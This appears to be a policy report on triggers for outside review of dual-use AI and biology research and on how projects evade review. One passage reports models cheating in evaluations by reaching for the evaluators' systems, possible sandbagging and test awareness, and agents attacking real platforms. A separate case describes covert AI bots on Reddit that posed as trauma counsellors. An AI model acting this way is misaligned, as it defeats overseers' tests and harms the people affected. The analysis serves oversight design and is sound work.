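Reviewers can usually recommend options besides approving or rejecting publication, such as warning the people affected, releasing the result in stages or waiting until a fixed date. A team that asks only whether it may publish is likely to get a less useful answer.

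### The capsid project's paper

When the capsid project ends, the partners will have a paper, a set of designs, the adapted model's weights and the records of how sixty volunteers performed to release. The biology policy only suggests that journals look more closely at certain papers, and a conference reviewer might not know which capsids are worrying. If the partners post a preprint first, journal or conference review would come too late.

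The partners should therefore ask a virologist and a gene-therapy specialist, neither employed by the university or the company, to look at the designs before anything goes online. These reviewers can see from the laboratory results which designs work, which nobody knew at the planning stage. They might find the paper harmless and still object to releasing the weights, since the model could produce designs that the team never tested. In that case, the partners could publish the paper and the safest designs, and delay releasing the weights until someone has tested what else the model can make.

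## Turning a capability evaluation into a trigger

The capsid project's partners may hold back their model's weights until someone has tested what else the model can design. That test leads to outside review only if someone has decided beforehand which results would call for review. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can look at the score and then find reasons not to worry about it.

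### Choosing the ability and the threshold

A test should measure an ability that bears directly on the harm. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) objected to asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", because the question is ambiguous, leaves too much out and is hard to put to a model trained on genetic sequences. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) listed specific abilities to test, such as designing changes that would help a pathogen spread or escape immunity. They prefer abilities to lists of pathogens because engineers increasingly combine parts of different organisms.

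They also want developers to set a threshold for each ability before testing, along with an action to take if a model reaches it. They cite an early example from Anthropic, which looked for a 25 per cent gain in accuracy on advanced weapons questions compared with using Google alone. Anyone with the results could check whether a model had reached that threshold. But a model may answer questions well long before it is useful in a laboratory.

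The unit of measurement also matters. A percentage score can't rise above 100, so two models with very different abilities may both score 97. Task length has no such ceiling. Testers can express a model's ability as the number of hours a specialist would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes reliably on its own.

### How early to refer

Reviewers need time, and developers keep improving the model while they work. A team should therefore refer a project before the ability reaches the threshold. This rule gives a date:

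Refer when U × E × 2^(m ÷ d) ≥ T

- U is the upper estimate of the ability today.
- E is an allowance for weak elicitation, meaning how much more the model might do if testers tried harder.
- m is the number of months until the next test has taken place and a review begun after it has finished.
- d is the number of months the ability takes to double.
- T is the threshold.

The delay, m, includes the time until the next test because the team's next chance to refer the project for outside review comes then. If the team waits until that test, the review still has to take place afterwards.

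In an invented example, a team's best estimate of its model's ability is 20 hours and its upper estimate is 40. The testers think a more determined effort would raise the result by half, so the allowance is 1.5. The next test is four months away and a review takes two months, so the delay is six months. The ability doubles every four months, and the threshold is 160 hours. The calculation is 40 × 1.5 × 2^(6 ÷ 4), or 60 × 2.83, which is about 170 hours.

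The team should refer the project now, although its best estimate is only one eighth of the threshold. That gap is three doublings. The upper estimate accounts for one doubling, the allowance for a little over half of one, and the delay for one and a half, which together slightly exceed the gap.

If the best estimate is right and the testers missed nothing, the model will reach only about 57 hours in six months, and this caution will have led to a needless referral.

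Multiplying several cautious figures can also exaggerate the danger. The ability may be at the top of its range, and the testers may have missed a lot, but both together are less likely than either alone. If both figures were worst cases for independent errors, a standard way of combining them would give about 45 hours today instead of 60. The final result would be 126 hours, and the team would not refer the project. But weak elicitation usually makes a model look less able than it is, so it doesn't cancel out like random error. The allowance should be the testers' best guess at the usual shortfall, and the team should apply it in full.

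A team can estimate that shortfall by giving its best testers extra time and better tools on a sample of tasks. If ordinary testing reaches 20 hours and this more thorough testing reaches 30, the allowance is a factor of 1.5.

### Which figure matters most

The table shows how the result of 170 hours changes when the team halves or doubles one figure and leaves the others alone.

| Figure changed | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
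| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper estimate (40 hours) | 85 | 339 |
| Elicitation allowance (1.5) | 113, at its minimum of 1 | 339 |
| Delay (6 months) | 101 | 480 |
| Doubling time (4 months) | 480 | 101 |

The delay and the doubling time have the largest effect because they are in the exponent. The doubling time is harder to estimate because it is a forecast. For example, METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If an ability had been doubling every four months and then sped up by an amount in that range, the formula would give anything from about 230 to about 1,360 hours.

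The team has more control over the delay. At these figures the model could reach the threshold in about 5.7 months, slightly before a review would finish if the team waited for the next test. If that test were three months away instead of four, the result would be 143 and the team could wait for the test. Frequent, cheap tests therefore prevent both needless referrals and missed cases.

Testing should also start during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, while developers are still building a model. A company that waits until a model is finished to test it has used up months of its margin without knowing it.

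### Test scores and laboratory work

No formula can make up for measuring the wrong ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this problem, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the experiment used the harmless adeno-associated virus. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

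Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

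Tests on a computer had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 novices and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study was small and the participants knew which group they were in, but enthusiasm is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

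Both studies used many of the same models, so most of the contrast probably comes from the tasks. Laboratory work requires practised manual skill and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Novices may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task. Participants with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

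The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored.

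If a policy required outside review once a model doubled novices' chance of success, a manager who read only "no significant difference" would not refer the model, and neither would one who used the best estimate of 1.4. The formula starts from the upper estimate of 2.62, which is above the threshold even before any allowance for elicitation or growth, so it treats a trial too small to rule out a doubling as a reason to refer the model.

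The trial may also have tested the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Robots could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, leading models matched or beat experts, and one model wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

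Trials like this are too slow to be the trigger. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February. If the ability doubled every four months, it would have grown almost threefold in between, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. Slow trials are better used to calibrate quick tests. Once researchers know what score on a computer test corresponds to a real gain in the laboratory, a developer can run that test every few weeks and refer a project to outside review when a model reaches that score.

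Some developers run a smaller trial instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing competitor. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but concedes that the sample was small, with one large outlier, and that the results were not statistically significant. The trial can't show that neither model helps, because it had no group working without AI. At best, it could show that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

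### Weak tests and models that cheat

The allowance for elicitation matters in practice. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company fell short in the policy's first year, which ended in autumn 2024. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin, and Anthropic said it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its methods.

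Three days hardly matter, but Anthropic's remedy might. To avoid rushed work, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An ability that doubles every four months would then grow about 2.8-fold between tests, up from 1.7-fold. Better elicitation could justify the longer interval only if it reduced the allowance by about the same factor as the extra delay increased growth. In the invented example it couldn't, because even perfect elicitation would only cut the allowance from 1.5 to 1.

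People who use a model can also fail to draw out its full capability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A trial with human participants may therefore understate what a more skilful user could get from the same model.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The AISI team looks for cheating in its tests and treats the number of cases it detects as a minimum. In one cyber test that the team had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. If testers miss the cheating, a high score can cause a needless referral. If a model deliberately underperforms, a project that needs review might not be referred, which is worse. This is a growing concern because models now often consider that they may be in a test, and AISI's *How AI systems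 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help people monitor them are weakening.

Even honest and thorough tests may stop giving a clear answer as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it had promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

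That promise is a good pattern for other triggers. When testers can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can switch to a rule that only requires comparing the model with an older one. This rule will produce some needless reviews, but the developer will no longer have to prove that the model is below the threshold.

An evaluation can also be hazardous enough to need review itself. In OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people.

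### Rules for projects

A trigger for models isn't enough to decide which research projects need review, because thousands of projects use the most capable models for harmless work, and a small team can make a weak model more dangerous. A referral rule for projects could depend on the model the team uses, the capability it aims to increase or the safeguards it removes. The table shows how each condition would apply to four invented projects.

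| Project | Uses a model past a threshold? | Aims to raise a listed ability? | Removes safeguards? | Outside review needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize malaria papers with a leading chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Train a small model to predict which viral mutations escape immunity | No | Yes | No, it never had any | Yes |
| Add virus data to an open model whose developers left it out | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
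| Switch off a chatbot's refusals to study why it flatters people | Perhaps | No | Yes | Probably not |

The choice of model is a poor trigger by itself. It would send the malaria summaries to review and miss the two projects that most need it. It is more useful as a reason for a quick internal check when a project is in the same field as the capability that worried the model's testers.

The ability a team aims to improve is a better guide, and it gives the right answer in all four cases. It can also be applied before training starts, because the team has usually stated its aim in a grant application. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, argue that developers should assume they will succeed. On that assumption, a team that tells its funder its model will predict immune escape can't avoid review by arguing that the model probably won't work.

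Removing safeguards should trigger review only when they protect against a listed ability. Otherwise the rule would catch much ordinary safety research, since testers often need a model that doesn't refuse. Even this narrower rule would rarely apply to specialized biological models. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 of them, which found that fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguards to remove.

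Together, these cases suggest referring any project that aims to raise a listed ability, can reasonably be expected to raise one, or removes a protection against one. The word "reasonably" leaves room for argument, much as "non-trivial" does in the federal biology policy. A second trigger that needs less judgment would therefore be useful.

### Listed abilities and sensitive data

Hanke and colleagues have already proposed both triggers for biological models. Under their proposal, a model would be reviewed before training if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or plan to train it on sensitive data.

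The capabilities come partly from a list by Pannu and colleagues, who adapted it from the experiments covered by the 2024 federal policy. The broader of its two groups includes making pathogens or toxins more harmful, hardier or harder to detect. The higher-priority group concerns human pandemics, and includes making a pathogen spread more easily between people and helping someone carry out the laboratory steps to build one. Pannu and colleagues offer these only as examples, so a project could improve a capability that deserves review but isn't on the list.

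Specialized models suit this approach because their developers usually know what they are building. Hanke and colleagues give EVEScape, a model built to predict which viral mutations would escape immunity, as one example. A general model of genomes or proteins is harder to judge because its developers don't design it for one task and may not foresee all its abilities.

The data trigger should help with general models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what the data could add to a model's abilities.

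| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing covered by the levels below; includes most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Accredited users |
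| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes some variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Screening beforehand |

Some evidence suggests that data works as a proxy for ability. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report that it improved on such tasks after some of them trained it further on data of the kind left out. But they acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If that becomes common, the scheme will have put too much sequence data in the lower levels.

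Hanke and colleagues would review any model trained on data from levels 1 to 4, and they expect this to affect only a small share of biological models. That expectation is doubtful because level 1 can include ordinary sequences from plant and animal viruses, and large public protein collections contain many of these. A general protein model trained on such a collection would need review unless its developers filtered those sequences out. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid part of this problem by restricting only newly created data. A workable compromise would be a short internal check for level 1 and outside review from level 2 upwards.

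The two proposals also differ on who should review projects. Under Hanke and colleagues' plan, a university's lead scientist would flag the project with help from an institutional board, while a company would use its own ethics board. Funders would also check grant applications. Much of this is internal review, and Hanke and colleagues recognize that scientists may not flag a model if doing so could cost them money. Bloomfield and colleagues would let the scientist classify the data first, but a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and an independent national board would review the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal, and the rules would apply regardless of who paid for the work.

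A national board would take an act of Congress, and federal policy has recently moved toward less review. The 2024 policy recommended voluntary review of computer models that directly enabled the design of dangerous agents, but the July 2026 policy leaves purely computational work largely exempt. Until that changes, a university or funder that wants these triggers will have to adopt them itself.

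### When a project's model changes

An approval can go out of date when the team changes its model. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left viruses infecting complex organisms out of the training data for an open genome model. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data from such viruses. A funder would have learned little about the altered version from a review of the original release.

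Smaller changes are common. Both novice studies added new models partway through. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about six weeks in, and to another Claude model four days before the end. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their data collection, though only 11 per cent of participants used it and it made no significant difference to the results. A team using a model over the internet may not choose the change, because the company can update the model at any time.

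Most updates make little difference to the ability that matters, so reviewing every one would be wasteful. A team could instead record which version it uses and seek a new review only when it trains the model on data from a higher level, weakens a relevant safeguard, or finds that the formula's result for the new version reaches the threshold. Suppose the old version's best estimate was 10 hours and its upper estimate was 20. With the other figures from the earlier example, the formula gives 85, below the threshold of 160. An update that doubles both estimates raises the result to 170, so the project must go to review even though its written plan has not changed.

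The threshold comparison works only if somebody has tested the new version. If nobody has, the team can assume that the ability has kept growing at the usual rate since the last test, and use that estimate to decide whether to refer the project.

Reviewers can also settle some changes in advance. Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, in which developers agree before training what they will do if a test gives a certain result. One of their examples is a commitment to offer a model only through controlled access if it can predict successful variants of viruses that were not in its training data. Such a commitment is easier to get before the work starts, when nobody has yet promised users the weights.

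### The capsid project's model

Under these rules, the capsid project would go to review before the partners adapted the model. Pannu and colleagues' list covers changes to the tissues a virus infects, and one of its examples is optimizing viral vectors (the carriers used in gene therapy) to evade immunity.

The data trigger would also apply, but it might rate the data as more dangerous than they are. Adeno-associated virus infects humans, so its sequences would be at least level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues define the higher levels largely by virus family. This virus is harmless, but it belongs to the same family as canine parvovirus, which spread among dogs worldwide in the late 1970s, and parvovirus B19, which causes a common childhood rash. Read literally, level 3 could cover the team's measurements of how well its capsids avoid antibodies. Reviewers should be able to move such data down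 a level if they record why.

The outcome of the review would probably depend on whether the model's skill extends to other viruses. The partners could agree at the start to test this with harmless stand-ins and to keep the weights private if the model did well. If the company replaced the underlying model between the volunteer study and the laboratory stage, the partners would have to repeat the test, even if the new version's capsids looked just like the old version's.

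## How projects stay below a trigger and how that shows

If the capsid partners replaced their model without telling anyone, the project would keep its approval even though the reviewers had approved it with a different model. A project can escape review this way because someone wants to avoid review or misreads the rule, or because the rule is ambiguous. The paperwork may look the same in all three cases, so a reviewer has to know what to compare it with.

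### Splitting a study between two organisations

Two organisations can divide a study so that neither part needs review, even though the whole study would. For example, a company runs a privately funded experiment on its customers, which the Common Rule doesn't cover. A university then analyses totals that don't identify anyone, which may not count as research on human subjects.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers with ties to Cornell University, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, published the study in the journal PNAS in June 2014.

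Cornell's ethics board had decided that no review was necessary. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares the university's explanation with other accounts of the study. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock saw only results, not the data. It described the two researchers' role as "initial discussions", analysing the results and helping to write the paper. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Both descriptions can be true if the initial discussions covered the design, in which case university researchers helped to plan an experiment on people that their board treated as someone else's finished work.

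The university's board had decided only that it had nothing to review, but PNAS policy required approval. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said the authors had told the journal that the board had approved the study and considered it "a pre-existing dataset". Fiske decided that PNAS should not second-guess the board.

The authors argued that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy and that no researcher read the posts, because software counted the words. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, confirmed in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. Verma was still concerned that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Facebook tests changes to its feed all the time, and might have run this experiment without Cornell.

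A reviewer can check for this kind of splitting by comparing the list of author contributions with the ethics statement. If the statement claims an exemption for using existing data, nobody relying on that exemption should have helped plan the data collection. Emails from before the collection would settle most doubts. A reviewer can also check affiliations. PNAS had to correct the paper to show that Guillory was a Cornell graduate student at the time of the study, which made the university's part in it easier to see.

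### Changing the study after approval

If a team changes its plan without telling the ethics committee, its paper can still cite the original approval.

In April 2024 an ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), one of the project's four studies involved AI chatbots in online forums. From November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers didn't tell the users or the volunteer moderators until they had finished posting.

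The moderators wrote in April 2025 that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it again (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). The researchers had also mentioned a provision that let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each, which makes it hard to say what the committee had approved.

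The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the new methods. In one condition, the AI tailored its argument to each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their past posts. In another, the team used a model fine-tuned on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum. The tailored comments persuaded 18 per cent of the people they answered and the fine-tuned model 9 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a generic AI and 3 per cent for human commenters. The researchers couldn't have known these results beforehand, but the new methods, which the committee apparently never saw, added a serious intrusion on privacy and hardly any persuasive power.

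Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that posing as a therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission and let users withdraw their data afterwards, but might not have foreseen that the AI would invent such identities. A committee reading an application seven months before the first comment was even less likely to foresee it.

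In their defence, the researchers said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They argued that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. They also said a team member had checked every comment for harm.

The university's account of the committee's opinion is less favourable to the team. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the team plainly didn't follow the last of these.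 But the advice wasn't binding, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the committee had no power to reject a study. Readers of the draft couldn't have known this from its statement that the committee had "approved" the work.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress. The researchers later decided not to publish.

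A reviewer needs the application as well as the approval number to find a change like this. The draft lists three experimental conditions, which someone could have checked against the application. The prompt for the profiling model, which 404 Media reproduced, also included the false claim that the users "have provided informed consent". Ethics committees that review AI studies should ask to see the prompts at the start and whenever they change.

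### Choosing a lenient reviewer

Some rules require outside review but let the applicant pick the reviewer. An applicant can then meet the trigger and still avoid serious scrutiny. Suppose each board would wrongly approve a dangerous study one time in ten, and the boards' mistakes are independent. An applicant who tries up to five boards has a 41 per cent chance of getting approval (1 − 0.9⁵).

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested this part of the system undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a company, a device to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device resembled examples of devices that the FDA classes as significant risks. The investigators chose three independent boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork and sent them the plan.

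Two boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved the plan unanimously after asking for simpler language in the consent form, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board accepted this without searching the FDA's public database.

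The investigators also invented an ethics board, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a surgical study to review, and five others enquired. HHS had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 institutional assurances a month, and they didn't check whether the information submitted was true. HHS officials thought further checks wouldn't be worthwhile, because a fraudulent applicant would probably be caught when it applied for federal money. That safeguard doesn't cover privately funded research, which involves no such application.

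ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast said it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions" and was reforming its reviews. The FDA then sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations, and the company announced it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

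The test showed that a careless board could approve a dangerous study, but not how often applicants look for such a board. GAO tested only three boards and picked them for their light paperwork. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006, after many of those it consulted doubted that shopping for a board was a common problem. Applicants also have good reason to prefer a quick reviewer, since a slow review can delay a trial by months.

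It is therefore useful to ask whether anyone else has already seen the plan and what they said. An undisclosed refusal is a bad sign, and so is an application withdrawn as soon as the questions became difficult. The questions an earlier reviewer asked are also evidence. One of the stricter boards noticed that the plan mentioned animal tests and asked for the results, while Coast never saw any. AI companies that hire evaluators could answer the same question by listing the evaluators they approached and, for any that didn't do the work, explaining why.

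### Relying on the project to report itself

A funder that is unsure whether a project needs further review can let it start on the condition that the researchers report any warning sign. Whether the project goes to review then depends on those researchers.

EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 it proposed to use hybrid viruses to infect mice that had a human receptor. According to a congressional letter, *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), NIH agreed in July 2016 on the condition that EcoHealth stop at once and notify NIH if a hybrid virus showed more than one log (a factor of ten) of growth in any group of mice.

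NIH did not refer the research to its parent department, HHS, under the 2017 framework for dangerous pathogens. NIH (2021) told Congress it had decided that the framework didn't apply because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans. It described the tenfold condition as an extra precaution that would prompt a second review if the virus exceeded the limit.

In an experiment during the 2018–19 grant year, mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. The report containing this result was due on 30 September 2019, but NIH didn't receive it until August 2021. The grant required EcoHealth to report the finding right away, and NIH accused it of failing to do so. NIH also stated that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have evolved into it.

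EcoHealth disputed both parts of the accusation. It said it had started to file the report in July 2019 but NIH's online system then locked it out. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) confirmed that someone began a report on the system that month but found no evidence of a complete upload. A letter from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) cites testimony by Michael Lauer, an NIH official, that a forensic audit found nothing to support EcoHealth's claim. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) also rejected the claim.

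EcoHealth also argued that the experiment had not shown enhanced growth and that, in any case, it had given NIH the relevant data in its April 2018 report. The inspector general took no position on the science. It recorded only that NIH, when it evaluated the late report, had found a result of the kind that EcoHealth should have reported immediately.

The evidence is much stronger on the late report than on the growth. A limit of "one log" leaves room for argument about what to compare and when. Suppose a hybrid virus reaches 30 times the level of the original on the second day after infection, but the two are equal by the sixth. The difference is about 1.5 logs on the second day and zero on the sixth. A researcher who looked only at the final measurement could honestly believe there was nothing to report. The inspector general found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how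 to comply.

NIH also missed the most obvious sign, the report's absence, and didn't follow up until nearly two years after the due date. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether its staff were following its policy of referring doubtful cases, and NIH generally agreed with the recommendations. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on the basis of the department's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024), and in January 2025 it barred the organisation for five years.

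Whoever oversees such a condition can keep a list of reports due and treat a missing one as a reason for review. The condition should specify the comparison, the day and the method of measurement. The July 2026 biology policy has a similar weakness, since it also relies on the investigator to give the 24-hour notice of unexpected results.

### Staying under a compute threshold

Compute thresholds look hard to avoid because developers can count operations. But somebody has to decide which operations belong to which model.

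A developer might train a model with 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, then spend another 0.4 × 10²⁵ teaching it to reason. If the developer treats these as separate training runs, each is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but together they come to 1.2 × 10²⁵. But Recital 111 of the EU AI Act adds together the computing for pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic data. California's SB 53 likewise counts the computing for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model.

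These rules work less well when several organisations share the training, because the Commission's one-third test for modified models applies separately to what each company adds. Three companies could each add 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The total would rise to 5.7 × 10²⁵, but no company would pass the one-third threshold. If they were working on the original developer's behalf, the Commission could reasonably treat their work as the developer's own.

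Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", leaves a larger gap. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and generates a trillion tokens of training text for the student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, including that text, takes about 4.8 × 10²⁴ more. The total is 6.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, although the student has learned from a model far above it. Recital 111 mentions the computation used to generate the text, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

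California's definition doesn't mention distillation either. A company that trained the teacher model would still be a frontier developer there, but it only has to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. It might therefore release the student model without disclosing whether outsiders had tested it. New York's original bill would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the state dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

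There is no well-documented case of an AI developer using these methods to escape a legal duty. The best parallel comes from export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The next month the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with the rate cut to 400. Nvidia said, correctly, that the chip met the government's test. A year later the government dropped the transfer rate from the test and restricted the A800 too.

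The A800 chip had changed mainly in the feature that the rule measured, which is a sign to look for in other cases. A model that stays just under a threshold but matches competitors well above it deserves similar scrutiny. The developer may simply have better methods or have distilled the model, which most companies do because small models are cheaper to run. A regulator could ask which earlier weights the training started from, which model generated the training data, and whether the company's engineers and lawyers use the same compute total. It could also compare reports from many developers. If many reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and hardly any reported 1.1 × 10²⁵, some were probably staying under the threshold on purpose, although the pattern wouldn't show which ones.

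### Rewriting the threshold

A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic publishes a dated list of its revisions, so readers can compare each change with what the company was about to do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows a similar comparison. The table gives two interpretations of each of four changes.

| Change | What happened around that time | If it was a retreat | If it was a correction |
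| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025: stops tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk | It released its o3 model the next day | It dropped a category in which its models had already reached "medium" risk | Persuasion fitted badly among catastrophic risks, and other company rules covered it |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025: excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard | It lowered the standard to one it could meet | Few companies could stop a skilled employee with legitimate access, and the old footnote was too narrow |
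| Anthropic, 24 February 2026: rewrites the whole policy | Two weeks earlier it had said that ruling out its threshold for automated research was becoming harder | It replaced duties that it would soon have had to meet | The old threshold required a judgment that nobody could make reliably |
| Anthropic, 2 April 2026: clarifies what doubling the rate of AI progress means | Five weeks earlier it had published the rewritten policy, and readers then pointed out unclear wording | It chose the reading that is harder to meet | The original wording already referred to progress |

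The May 2025 change is the most awkward for Anthropic. The standard was meant to prevent theft of the weights of models that might help someone make a weapon. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Just before the standard first took effect, Anthropic added a footnote excluding sophisticated insiders in general. It called the revision minor. The change may also have been realistic, since guarding against one's own engineers is among the hardest problems in security. But a company that finds it can't meet a standard can say so and apply for an exception in public, and outsiders would learn more from that than from a footnote.

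Until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models once it crossed the research threshold. The new policy widens the company's duties by requiring regular Risk Reports even if no model has crossed that threshold. But it also loosens some of the company's promises to delay development by making them depend on what competitors are doing. The list of revisions links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0, the largest change, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves.

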